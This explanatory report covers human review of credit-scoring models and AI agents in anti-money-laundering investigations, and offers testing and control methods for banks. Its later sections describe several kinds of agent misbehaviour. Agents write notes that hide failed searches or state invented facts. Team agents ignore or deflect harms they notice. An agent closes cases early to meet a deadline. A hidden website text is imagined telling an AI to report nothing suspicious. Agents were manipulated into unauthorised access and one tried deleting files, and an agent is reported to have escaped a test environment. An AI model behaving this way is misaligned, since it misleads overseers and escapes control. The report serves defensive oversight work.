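The FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2024), whose text dates from 2007, defines a low-side override as approving an applicant who fails the system's criteria and a high-side override as refusing one who passes. The names come from credit scores on which a high number is good, so approving the plasterer is a low-side override even though her risk score was high.

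Overrides bring in information that the scoring system doesn't consider, but the FDIC warns that a high volume of them is equivalent to having no cut-off. The agency accepts that the rate may rise temporarily while staff learn to trust a new system. Examiners check the number and types of overrides, whether managers review the reports, and how the resulting loans perform.

The first control is a short list of permitted reasons for overriding a score, such as a temporary loss of income that has ended or a guarantee missing from the model's inputs. Each reason should require specific evidence. "Good customer" shouldn't be on the list, because it could mean that the customer has repaid reliably for ten years or that they are friends with the branch manager.

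Limits on the size of an override keep the loss from a single mistake affordable. A bank might let analysts approve up to £10,000 for applicants scored up to 20%, and require a senior analyst's approval beyond either limit. Among the suppliers in the slider experiment, some had to follow the recommendation strictly, some could make limited changes, and others needed senior management's approval. A monthly quota on overrides is worse, because a bank could refuse an applicant with excellent evidence only because she applied after the quota had run out. The bank should instead investigate any sudden rise in overrides.

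A second approver is useful only if they look at the evidence. It helps if they read the documents before reading the first analyst's conclusion and have no sales target that depends on the decision.

The bank should track results by analyst but interpret them cautiously. If 4 of an analyst's 20 overrides end in default, the rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 42%. That result justifies reading the files, but the sample is too small to justify disciplining the analyst.

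Tracking overrides by customer group requires comparing people with similar scores. Suppose 1,000 applicants from each of two groups score between 15% and 20%, and analysts approve 60 from one group and 30 from the other. The difference might reflect the documents applicants supplied or who received a phone call, so someone should compare the files. The bank can compare groups only where the law allows it to hold or estimate the necessary data.

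Changing analysts' incentives can ease some problems and worsen others. In July 2024 the Chinese lender began giving equal weight to the number of loans officers approved and their default rates when judging their performance. Information about family support and business prospects then added more to profit, and hometown ties did less harm. But the losses associated with tiredness, pressure from colleagues and distrust of the model grew.

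### Were 250 overrides worth making?

Suppose another lender refuses applicants with a risk score of 10% or more unless an analyst overrides the score. Analysts approved 250 such applicants, and 30 (12%) defaulted. Of 1,000 applicants who narrowly passed, with scores between 7% and 9%, 80 (8%) defaulted. At a lender where higher scores mean lower risk, applicants who narrowly pass have scores just above the cut-off.

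The overrides did worse, as their scores predicted. The gap was four percentage points (95% confidence interval about zero to nine), so the analysts probably accepted riskier borrowers than the policy normally allows, though the true gap could be tiny.

The lender should judge the analysts' skill by comparing the 12% with the default rate the model predicted for the same people. If their average score was 16%, the model predicted 40 defaults, 10 more than occurred. That suggests the analysts picked the better risks among applicants who failed. But the confidence interval for the 12% runs from about 8.5% to 16.6%, so chance could also explain the difference. The comparison also assumes that the model is accurate for people with such high scores.

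Even skilful overrides can lose money. If a repaid loan earns £600 and a default costs £5,400, the lender breaks even at a default rate of 10%. The 220 good loans earned £132,000 and the 30 defaults cost £162,000, a loss of £30,000. Approving 250 similar applicants without selection would have lost an expected £90,000, so the analysts may have avoided many bad loans and still approved too many. Given the confidence interval, the long-run result of lending to such a group could range from a gain of about £20,000 to a loss of about £100,000.

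The reasons that analysts recorded may show which overrides to keep.

| Recorded reason | Loans | Defaults | Default rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary loss of income, now over | 100 | 6 | 6% | 3% to 13% |
| Guarantee the model doesn't consider | 50 | 3 | 6% | 2% to 16% |
| Long-standing customer | 70 | 15 | 21% | 13% to 32% |
| Other | 30 | 6 | 20% | 10% to 37% |

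The lender has good reason to stop accepting "long-standing customer" as a reason for an override without further evidence, because even the low end of that interval is above the break-even rate. The results for the other groups are less certain. A lender that splits its overrides by enough reasons, branches and analysts will find some bad results by chance, so it should check whether the pattern continues in the next year's loans.

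### Refusals leave no result to check

Suppose the analysts also refused 100 applicants whose risk scores averaged 6%. The model predicted that 94 of them would repay. The analysts may have noticed problems that the model missed, or they may have turned away 94 good customers. The lender can't tell which, because it never sees whether refused applicants would have repaid.

Lenders sometimes use reject inference to estimate how refused applicants would have performed. The FDIC points out that these estimates depend on assumptions. If the lender assumes that refused applicants would have performed like approved ones with the same scores, it has already assumed that the analysts' extra information was worthless, so it can't use the estimates to test whether that information helped.

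A lender can still check the facts behind a refusal, such as whether a payslip was forged. A second analyst can assess a sample of the files without seeing the first decision. Where the law permits, the lender can also find out whether refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders, though those loans may have had different terms. The Chinese lender has fewer options, because privacy rules prevent it from keeping information about applications it rejects.

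The most direct test is to approve a random sample of the refused applicants, leaving out any with suspected fraud or loans they clearly can't afford. The FDIC considers it too expensive and potentially harmful to lend to rejected applicants merely to improve a model. That objection is weaker here, because these applicants' scores were good enough for approval. If the scores are right, each trial loan should earn £240 on average. If the analysts are right and 30% would default, 20 trial loans would lose about £24,000, and some borrowers would be left with debts they couldn't repay.

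Without such checks, a bank can see an analyst's mistakes only in the loans the analyst approved. Judging analysts by default rates alone gives them a reason to refuse anyone doubtful, so the bank should also compare how often each analyst refuses applicants with similar scores.

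## Testing whether human review catches errors

The loan officers and suppliers in those lending studies improved on a model's recommendations partly because they had information the model lacked. A reviewer without extra information, or without time to use it, may add only cost and delay. In its June 2026 draft, the Financial Stability Board lists the assumption that "human involvement ensures effective oversight" among the misconceptions that can weaken oversight of AI. The draft advises firms to assess whether their reviewers are effective but does not specify how.

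### What happens when people and AI decide together

To find out whether a reviewer helps, researchers need to compare the results of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that made this comparison, published between January 2020 and June 2023. In over 95% of the systems, a person received the AI's input and made the final decision, as an analyst does in a review band.

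The pooled results use Hedges' *g*, which measures the difference between two averages in standard deviations. A positive value means the person and AI together did better.

| Person with AI, compared with | *g* |
|---|---|
| Person alone | +0.64 |
| Whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| AI alone, where the AI was better | −0.54 |
| Person alone, where the person was better | +0.46 |

In one of the experiments, the AI alone was 73% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews. People were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI's advice, so the advice helped them, but the AI alone was still more accurate. In an experiment with the same design and an equally accurate AI, people classifying pictures of birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

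Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the data. The October 2026 version pools 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (+0.53) and worse than the better of the two working alone (−0.35), although only 171 results allowed the second comparison. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work. The new analysis excludes simple predictive models, so the 2024 figures are probably a better guide to reviewing a credit score, and the 2026 figures to reviewing an AI-written credit memo.

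Results varied widely between experiments in both analyses, so a bank cannot assume that its own analysts match the average. It can, however, run the same three-way comparison. Even if its analysts do better with the model than without it, the model might do just as well alone.

### The European Commission's lending and hiring experiment

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to lend to or hire.

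The applicants were real people who had taken part in an earlier stage. For the lending task, they had received a small sum that tripled in value, then decided how much to pay back. The bankers' pay depended on how much one of their chosen applicants had repaid.

The researchers divided the professionals at random into three groups. One group of 460 decided alone. Another 474 received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 from a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told its users that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

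Despite that warning, the professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Professionals who decided without AI favoured women, those using the fair AI favoured neither gender, and those using the generic AI favoured men. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

The professionals didn't follow either AI closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice, and as a group they earned no more with AI than without it. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion (rejecting useful advice because it comes from a machine) rather than automation bias. A bank that checked only for reviewers who approve everything would have missed this problem.

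The experiment was much simpler than real lending. The professionals saw six characteristics of each applicant, could not ask for a bank statement and had only a few euros at stake. In follow-up interviews, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and complained, as many analysts could, that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the Joint Research Centre, concludes in its summary that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

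A simulated hiring experiment at the University of Washington also found that people's choices reflected the bias in AI suggestions, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Participants chose three of five candidates to interview, first without AI and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased suggestions. Four of the five candidates were equally qualified.

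### Why reviewers accept bad advice

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI.

Many banks have built that extra work into their software. If accepting a recommendation takes one click, while overriding it requires a reason, two documents and a senior colleague's approval, a tired analyst will tend to accept. The controls on overrides described earlier are still worth having, and a bank could offset this side effect by also asking for a short written reason when an analyst accepts.

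*Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes, in a summary of earlier research, that explanations can increase over-reliance on AI, but reduce it when checking the AI's output is easier than doing the task alone. A reviewer can easily check "Income fell in May" against a bank statement, but a list of 40 weighted variables is harder to check and may only make the score look more authoritative. The same summary reports that people rely on AI less when they have to decide before seeing its recommendation, which strengthens the case for sometimes hiding the score at first.

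Reviewers may also get worse at catching errors as they gain experience with a model. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes research in which people relied more over time on systems that gave them direct answers, and were less able to notice even obvious mistakes the systems later made. The article gives no sample sizes, so the size of the effect is unclear, but the finding is still a good reason to test analysts after six months with a model as well as in their first week.

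### Can human oversight make a bad system look safe?

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. Green surveyed 41 policy documents, most of them passed or proposed laws, and concluded that most research suggests people cannot reliably perform the oversight these policies require. The requirement then legitimises algorithms that an agency should have rejected, because everyone assumes a person will catch the mistakes. It also lets the agency and the software vendor shift blame for a harmful decision to the official who approved it.

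The same thing could happen in a bank. Suppose a risk committee has doubts about a lending model but approves it because analysts will review every refusal. If the analysts then overturn almost none, the committee has relied on a safeguard that doesn't work. When an applicant complains, the file shows an analyst's name, so the analyst appears responsible for the model's decision.

Green would keep human oversight of government algorithms, but would require an agency to first justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The agency would then have to publish its case and obtain public approval. Banks don't seek public approval for their models, but a model risk committee could demand the same evidence before launch.

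Others reply that review can work under the right conditions. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) argues that effective oversight requires causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions, and that these four conditions are together sufficient. An analyst needs the authority to change the decision, enough information about the case and the model, the ability to stay attentive, and a willingness to make the effort. Time and incentives largely determine whether analysts have the last two. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that firms can encourage good intentions by making the job itself motivating.

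These conditions define effective oversight and make a useful checklist, but they don't show whether a particular bank has achieved it. They are also hard to meet. The Ford School (2025), where Green teaches, quotes Green's comment to the *Financial Times* that overseers "are on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. The two positions are closer than they seem, because Green would accept oversight supported by evidence. Regulators also tend to care more about accountability for the whole process than about whether a reviewer is present, so a bank needs to measure which errors its reviewers catch.

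### Agreement rates

The easiest test uses the bank's existing records to compare how often the model is wrong with how often analysts disagree with it. Suppose the model's recommendations are wrong in 8% of the cases that analysts review, and the analysts disagree with the model in 3%. An analyst can correct a yes-or-no recommendation only by disagreeing with it, so the analysts catch at most three in eight errors, even if every disagreement is justified.

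For this test, the bank has to define an error as a recommendation that a careful expert with the full file would reverse. If a borrower defaults after losing their job a year into the loan, the default doesn't mean the approval was a mistake.

Some of the analysts' disagreements will themselves be mistakes. In 1,000 cases, the model makes 80 errors and the analysts disagree 30 times. If they are right in *r* of those disagreements, they remove *r* errors and add 30 − *r* new ones, so the number left is

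80 − *r* + (30 − *r*) = 110 − 2*r*.

| Disagreements in which the analysts are right | Errors removed | New errors | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 30 | 30 | 0 | 50 |
| 20 of 30 | 20 | 10 | 70 |
| 15 of 30 | 15 | 15 | 80 |
| 10 of 30 | 10 | 20 | 90 |

If the analysts are right in half of their disagreements, the bank has paid for 1,000 reviews and still has 80 errors. If they are right in less than half, it has more errors than before. When one kind of error costs much more than the other, the bank should weight errors by cost instead of just counting them.

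A high agreement rate doesn't prove rubber-stamping, because excellent analysts will agree about 99% of the time with a model that errs in only 1% of cases. For AI agents, the Financial Stability Board's draft suggests investigating both people who consistently approve recommendations without changes and overrides that indicate the system is badly out of line with what the firm wants. Changes in the agreement rate can reveal more than its level. If an analyst agrees with the model 94% of the time in the morning and 99.5% after four o'clock, the most likely explanation is tiredness, unless the later cases are easier.

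### Blind second review

The agreement test depends on knowing the model's error rate. A bank can estimate it by giving a sample of cases to second reviewers who see neither the model's recommendation nor the first analyst's decision. A senior investigator with more time then checks every case where anyone disagreed with the model, to confirm which recommendations were wrong.

Suppose the bank does this for 1,000 cases. The first analysts caught 30 confirmed errors and the second reviewers caught 48, including 18 that the first had also caught. The second reviewers therefore found 18 of the first group's 30 errors, or 60%. If they found the same share of all errors, their 48 must be 60% of the total, which makes the total 80. In general, if the two reviews find *a* and *b* errors, with *m* found by both, the estimated total is

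*ab* / *m*.

The two reviews found 60 different errors out of an estimated total of about 80, so about 20 escaped both. The first analysts caught an estimated 37.5% of errors (18 out of 48). These estimates are rough because the numbers are small, and the true total could plausibly be anywhere from 60 to 100.

The formula assumes that an error missed in one review is no more likely to be missed in the other. But some errors are hard for anyone to spot, so the true number of errors is probably higher than the estimate, and the detection rate lower.

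Comparing analysts who see the model's recommendation with second reviewers who don't gives some idea of whether the recommendation is misleading people. If the bank assigns analysts to the two roles at random, and the second reviewers catch 60% of errors while the first group catches 37.5%, showing the recommendation may be harmful. Part of the gap may arise because second reviewers know they are checking someone else's work and take more care.

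### Seeded cases with known answers

The most direct test is to put cases with known answers into the normal queue. The risk function could take old files in which the bank later confirmed a mistake, such as a forged payslip or another person's missed payments, and pair each with the model's wrong recommendation. Analysts should know that the bank uses test cases, but not which ones they are. Once the analyst decides, the software must withdraw the test case so that no letter goes out, no money moves and no suspicion is reported to the authorities.

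Suppose the bank seeds 200 errors and the analysts catch 130. The detection rate is 65%, and its standard error is

√(0.65 × 0.35 / 200) = 3.4 percentage points.

The team's estimated catch rate is 65%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7 percentage points on either side. The sample is large enough to judge the team but not individual analysts. If one analyst saw 20 of the cases and caught 13, the margin would be about 21 points.

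The bank also needs seeded cases in which the model is right, because an analyst who rejected every recommendation would catch every error. Suppose the analysts wrongly reverse 10 of 200 correct recommendations, or 5%. In 1,000 ordinary cases with 80 errors, a 65% detection rate means they would catch 52 errors and miss 28. They would also reverse 46 of the 920 correct recommendations, leaving 74 errors in all, only six fewer than without review.

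The bank should compare these results with how often analysts disagree with the model in ordinary work. If the model is wrong in 8% of cases and analysts catch 65% of its errors, they must disagree with it in at least 5.2% of cases. If they disagree in only 3%, the seeded errors may be easier than real ones, the analysts may have learned to recognise them, or the model may err less often than the bank thinks. The bank should find out why before it tells its board that analysts catch 65% of errors.

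Seeded cases also need to be rare, because analysts who expect an error in every fifth file will probably search harder than usual. If ten analysts each clear 60 files a day and 2% of those files are seeded, the bank can run 400 test cases, half of them with wrong recommendations, in about seven weeks.

This test works badly for ambiguous cases, where even experts disagree. HIIG, a German internet research institute, argues in a case study of credit lending that human judgement is indispensable in those cases. A bank can test that claim by having several experienced people judge the same ambiguous files blind, then checking whether analysts' decisions match the panel's majority more often than the model's do.

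### Time per case

An analyst who clears 60 files in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each. If comparing payslips with bank statements takes at least three minutes, and a third of the files close in under 40 seconds, nobody checked the documents in those files. The software's logs may also show whether the analyst opened the documents.

A short review time can show that an analyst didn't review a file, but a long one isn't proof of review because the analyst may have left the file open while doing something else. Setting a minimum time would only encourage analysts to wait before clicking.

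Review times are more useful alongside seeded cases. Suppose analysts closed 80 of the 200 seeded errors in under a minute and caught 32 of them, or 40%. They spent longer on the other 120 and caught 98, or 82%. Some of this difference arises because analysts spend longer on a file once they notice a problem, so the bank can't conclude that more time would double the detection rate. It could test the effect of extra time by giving randomly chosen analysts 40 files a day instead of 60 for a month and comparing the two groups' detection rates.

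### What to change when a test fails

The pattern of missed errors usually suggests a remedy.

| What the tests show | Likely problem | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Detection falls late in the day or when the queue is long | Time | Send analysts fewer cases, or hire more of them |
| Analysts miss errors that one particular document would reveal | Information | Show that document beside the score and the reasons for it |
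| Notes mention a problem, but the analyst agreed anyway | Authority or effort | Let analysts override within limits, and make agreeing take as much work |
| Analysts who see the recommendation miss errors that blind reviewers find | Automation bias | Ask for a provisional decision before showing the score |
| Analysts often reverse correct recommendations | Guidance or algorithm aversion | Specify valid reasons for overriding, and tell analysts how earlier cases turned out |
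| Fast analysts miss the most errors and earn the largest bonuses | Incentives | Reward the quality of decisions as well as speed |

The last change follows the Financial Stability Board's draft, which suggests that firms use performance measures that reward good oversight decisions. Results from seeded cases could serve as such a measure for a team, though rarely for one person.

A bank can also have analysts verify the payslips, ask the applicant about unusual months and enter the corrected facts for the model to score again, instead of forming a second opinion on the score. In 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI divided the work. That finding comes from comparing different experiments, so another difference between them could explain it. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned separate parts of a task in advance, and their average gain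 was too uncertain to be conclusive.

After any change, the bank should test again with new seeded cases. An improvement from 130 to 140 errors caught out of 200 could easily be chance. The analysts would need to catch about 150 before the bank could be fairly confident that the change had worked.

If the results stay poor, the bank should consider removing the review step. If the model alone makes fewer errors than the model and analysts together, and the law allows it, the bank can let the model decide, audit a random sample of decisions and keep an appeals process for customers. The analysts can then spend their time on cases where they know something the model doesn't. If analysts alone are more accurate, the bank could withdraw the model instead.

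Before removing human review everywhere, the bank could skip it for a random half of the cases and use blind audits to compare errors in the two halves. Such a trial can detect only large effects, since the bank would need about 31,000 audited cases in each half to distinguish an error rate of 8% from one of 7.4%.

If the law requires a human reviewer but tests keep showing that the reviewer misses errors, the bank should rate the model's risk as if nobody were reviewing its output. If that rating is too high, the bank should stop using the model for that decision.

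## When AI agents investigate the cases

The analysts in those tests open the payslips and bank statements themselves. When an AI agent investigates, it gathers the records, searches for adverse news, compares possible explanations, drafts the case note and recommends whether to close or escalate the alert. The analyst then reviews the agent's account of the evidence. If that account leaves out an important fact, even a careful analyst may approve a bad decision.

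### One alert, from opening to decision

Suppose the café whose monthly cash deposits rose from £9,000 to £31,000 has its account at a bank that uses such an agent. The monitoring model raises the alert as before. The agent receives it, along with written guidance and tools that the head of financial crime compliance has approved.

The agent works in rounds. *AMLBench* (2026), a set of test cases built from real blockchain incidents, describes the process for an agent that traces funds. In round *t*, the language model chooses an action *a* using the guidance *g*, the tool descriptions *D* and the history *H* of what it has done and found so far:

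*a*ₜ = π(*g*, *D*, *H*ₜ₋₁).

The action might be a request for all transfers out of one account. The results go into the history, and the model chooses its next action. The investigation ends when the model makes no more requests and submits a result in the correct format. The model therefore decides when it has enough evidence, and a format check can't reveal that it stopped too early.

For the café, the agent reads a year of transactions, the customer file and the note on last year's closed alert. It looks up the two companies at the same address, then searches for news about the owner. Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank (2026), in *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance*, built an agent to do this kind of search. It finds and reads documents on the web, then gives each person an "Adverse Media Index" score. They tested it on politically exposed people (such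 as senior officials), people on watchlists, people under sanctions, and clean names from academic sources. The agent could distinguish high-risk from low-risk people. A café owner may be harder to assess, because the only result might be a local news story about someone with the same name.

The agent then weighs the explanations and drafts a note recommending closure. The table compares three sentences from this hypothetical note with the evidence in the agent's log.

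| Sentence in the note | Evidence in the log |
|---|---|
| "The rise in cash is consistent with a second branch." | The café pays rent to a second landlord. Its wages and card takings have risen by half. |
| "Searches found no adverse information about the linked companies." | The register returned a record for one company. The search for the other timed out. |
| "The transfers abroad pay a coffee importer." | The payee has "Coffee" in its name. The file contains no invoice. |

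The note reads well, and an analyst with eight minutes might accept it. An analyst who checks the log would see that a second branch explains only part of the change, because cash deposits more than tripled while card takings rose by half. The agent never found out who owns the second company, and it guessed what the foreign payments were for.

The agent has done most of the investigation, but people still make the final decisions. The analyst reruns the failed search, asks the café for invoices and escalates the case. The reporting officer then decides whether the bank has a suspicion it must legally report, and the head of business banking decides whether to keep the account.

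### What banks and researchers have measured

First National Bank of Omaha says its AI agents halve the time needed to research fraud, sanctions and money-laundering alerts (Crosman, 2026, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*). The bank has $34.6 billion in assets, according to *FNBO Seizes the Agentic AI Advantage*, a case study by its supplier, Nasdaq Verafin. An agent can save time by skipping a search that would have revealed a crime, so banks need to measure missed cases as well as research time.

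*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) reports on a month of live use of a system for finding money mules, people who let criminals move money through their accounts. Three full-time analysts judged the alerts. A language model explained why the system had flagged each account, which is a narrower role than a full agent's.

| | Earlier rule-based reports | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts per month | 211 | 302 |
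| Yield (share of alerts that proved worthwhile) | 61% | 89% |
| Worthwhile alerts, calculated from the rows above | 129 | 269 |
| Other alerts | 82 | 33 |

The team had more than twice as many worthwhile alerts and less than half as many false ones. That difference is too large to be chance, but much of it probably came from better detection, which the bank introduced together with the written explanations. The analysts also saw those explanations when they judged the alerts. A persuasive explanation could have raised the yield by making weak alerts look suspicious, and blind second reviews would show whether it did. Yield also doesn't measure how many mules the system failed to flag.

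The analysts said the explanations made triage less tiring and drew their attention to non-financial warning signs they might not normally monitor. They also thought the language model could help identify risky accounts before much money had moved.

*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) compared several ways of sorting money-laundering alerts. A language model working alone had an F1 score of 0.41, worse than conventional machine learning. F1 combines the share of suspicious alerts a system finds with the share of its flags that are correct, so a system with 41% on both would score 0.41. The best results came from a system that made the language model retrieve evidence and then checked its answers.

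The study dates from April 2026, and newer models would probably score higher, so 0.41 is a poor guide to what agents can do now. The advantage of retrieving evidence is more likely to last, because no model can work out who owns a company from an alert that doesn't mention the owner.

A bank can run a similar comparison on its own past cases, as long as the agent sees only records that existed when the alert was open. Otherwise a later news story about the owner's arrest would give away the answer. The bank should also include cases that analysts closed by mistake, because an agent that agrees with every past decision will repeat those mistakes.

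### How a good case note can mislead

When people write case notes, missing evidence often shows in the text. An analyst who never found out who owns a company might write nothing about the owner, or write "still waiting for the register". A language model can produce a smooth paragraph whether or not it found the owner, so the quality of the writing is no longer a clue to the quality of the investigation.

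*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* measures three kinds of error in such notes: figures that don't match the evidence, references to policies that don't exist, and statements that no cited evidence supports. Software can check for all three, and the third check should catch the invented coffee importer. The sentence about the linked companies might pass, because it is literally true that the searches found nothing adverse. To catch that omission, the bank needs a list of what a complete investigation contains and software that compares the log with that list.

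The reasons in a note may also differ from what produced the recommendation. The café note cites the second branch, but the agent may have recommended closure mainly because an analyst closed last year's alert. The bank can test this with a counterfactual check, changing one fact and running the case again. If the agent still recommends closure after the bank removes the rent and wage payments from the file, the second branch probably didn't decide the case. The bank should run each version several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same question.

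Long investigations provide more chances for error. The Financial Stability Board's June draft notes that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps and make a mistake in any of them. If each of 200 steps has a 0.1% chance of error, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in a case is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ = 18%.

With a 1% chance of error per step, it is 87%. Many of these errors will be harmless, and the agent may correct some itself. But one failed search near the start can affect every later step, because the model keeps drawing on the same history.

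An agent can also repeat the same mistake in thousands of cases. If a bank's agent handles 40,000 alerts a year and in 2% of them treats a failed search as a search that found nothing, it will write 800 misleading notes. An analyst with the same habit who handles 2,000 alerts a year would write 40, and colleagues with different habits might notice. But the agent's mistake is easier to correct. The bank can search the logs for failed queries, find all 800 cases and investigate them again, which it could not do for an analyst who kept no record of failed searches.

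Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, makes the related argument that an agent can cause trouble by taking an unexpected action in pursuit of the goal the bank gave it, and that the problems can compound as it continues to work. For example, an agent told to finish every alert within five days might close cases whose records have not arrived. Its figures would look excellent until someone reinvestigated those cases.

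### When several agents share a case

A bank can divide an investigation among several agents. *Co-Investigator AI* (2025) describes a system in which specialist agents look for signs of particular crimes, another agent drafts the narrative for a suspicious activity report, and a validation agent immediately checks each draft. The validation agent compares the draft with the specialists' findings and with narratives the bank approved earlier. It can therefore catch a draft that misreports the findings, but it may miss an error in the findings themselves. Comparing drafts with earlier narratives also makes them more consistent, but it can carry over mistakes from those narratives.

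Dividing the work also risks what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, where each member of a group does less about a problem because someone else might deal with it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this happens among AI agents. The tasks were not financial investigations, so the size of the effects may not carry over to money-laundering alerts.

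In the main experiment, agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their goals were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The test set had 28 sepsis patients out of 100, so catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people. That would bring the average cost to at least $1,445, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. In some runs one agent did all the work, while in others a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents, all using the same underlying model.

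The teams usually made the less safe choice. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points below that of the single agent's software. With Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. In a second task, building a news recommender that avoided misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A bank therefore can't assume that a more capable model will make a safer team, or that a team that does well on fraud alerts will do well on money laundering.

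Srinivasan and colleagues then changed how the teams worked. The table shows the gain in the share of sepsis cases caught, compared with an ordinary team. The last column shows the gain after adjusting for whether any agent tested the finished system, noticed the harm and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Gain, in percentage points | Gain not explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
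| One agent alone | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | 31.8 | 12.0 |

Those three behaviours account for 84% of the single agent's advantage. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole system, and when they noticed harm they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to another agent. The safety lead, an agent with authority to change any part of the system, largely solved the problem. The written specification seems to have worked differently, by making each agent more cautious.

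The explanation is plausible but not certain. The language model that labelled the agents' behaviour from their transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced the labels. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when their instructions focused on safety, so adding another agent to check the output may not make a bank's system safer. In the café case, the agent that retrieves records may log the failed search and stop, while the drafting agent writes up whatever it receives. A bank could make a lead agent responsible for the whole case, with the power to reopen any step, and give every agent a written standard for a complete investigation. It could then test the agents by making a search fail on purpose. A named person would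 still have to be accountable for the result.

### Controls on what an agent can do

The American guidance on model risk excludes AI agents, so banks there have to choose many of these controls themselves. Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC framework suggests what a bank might write down before launch: what the agent is for, what it is not for, who may start it, which data and systems it may use, what actions it may take, and when a person should review or suspend it. For the café's bank, part of that document could look like this:

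| Action | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Read this customer's transactions and case notes | Act alone |
| Read other customers' records | Act alone if an address or payment links them to the case, otherwise ask an analyst |
| Search news and company registers | Act alone |
| Contact the customer | Draft a message for an analyst to send |
| Close or escalate the alert | Recommend, for an analyst to decide |
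| Report a suspicion | Draft the report for the reporting officer |
| Hold or move money | No access |
| Change its own instructions or permissions | No access |

The bank should enforce these limits in the systems the agent connects to, because an agent may disregard a written instruction. Criminals can also try to give an agent instructions. For example, the café's owner could hide text on the café's website telling any AI system that reads it to report nothing suspicious. DIGIT describes a case study in the Financial Stability Board's final report, in which a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to access unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files. Such an attempt fails if the agent's account has no permission to delete files.

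The Financial Stability Board's draft calls this "least privilege" and applies it to an agent's sub-agents too. For agents that handle money, the draft suggests denying access to payment systems unless a person carries out the transaction, and requiring human approval or two authorisations above a set value. A value limit needs to apply to the total as well as to each payment, so that small sums, like the refunds in the earlier example, can't add up to a large loss.

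Each agent should also have its own identifier. If an agent closes alerts under an analyst's login, nobody will be able to separate its decisions from the analyst's in the records. The bank should record the version of the model and its instructions as well, so it can find every case a faulty version handled.

The draft recommends recording an agent's key intermediate steps, including its reasoning at each decision point, the tools and data it used, the outcome, and how it interpreted success. The last item could reveal that an agent counts closing an alert as success. Logs can also show that an agent went beyond its task, for example by reading 400 customers' records to investigate one café. The agent's stated reasoning deserves less weight than the record of its actions, for the reasons given earlier.

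One design for cyber-security alerts makes the log harder to ignore. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), a language model plans the investigation, but ordinary software fetches the records and puts them in a ledger. The model must cite ledger entries for its conclusion and give a confidence level. Another part of the system can challenge the case as incomplete, and a "judge" can keep it open for another round of evidence gathering. At the café's bank, the agent would have had no register entry to cite for the second company. Financial investigators could use the same design, though its value would depend on whether the challenges identify important missing evidence.

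Finally, the bank needs a way to stop the agent that does not rely on the agent obeying a command. The Express Tribune reports that in July an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The bank should be able to cancel the agent's access to every system at once, then return its unfinished cases to analysts.

The bank should also rehearse switching the software off. As with the lending model, the analysts may not keep up without it, so the bank needs to decide beforehand which alerts can wait. It should also keep some analysts in practice at investigating without the software, since the Financial Stability Board's final report identifies loss of skills among staff as a risk of using AI.

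### Should agents close low-risk alerts alone?

Suppose the agent recommends closing 24,000 of the bank's 40,000 alerts as low-risk, and 48 of these (0.2%) are suspicious. If an analyst spends 20 minutes approving each closure, the approvals take 8,000 hours a year, or about five full-time jobs. If the analysts mostly read the agent's notes and catch a quarter of the mistakes, they will find 12 suspicious cases in those 8,000 hours.

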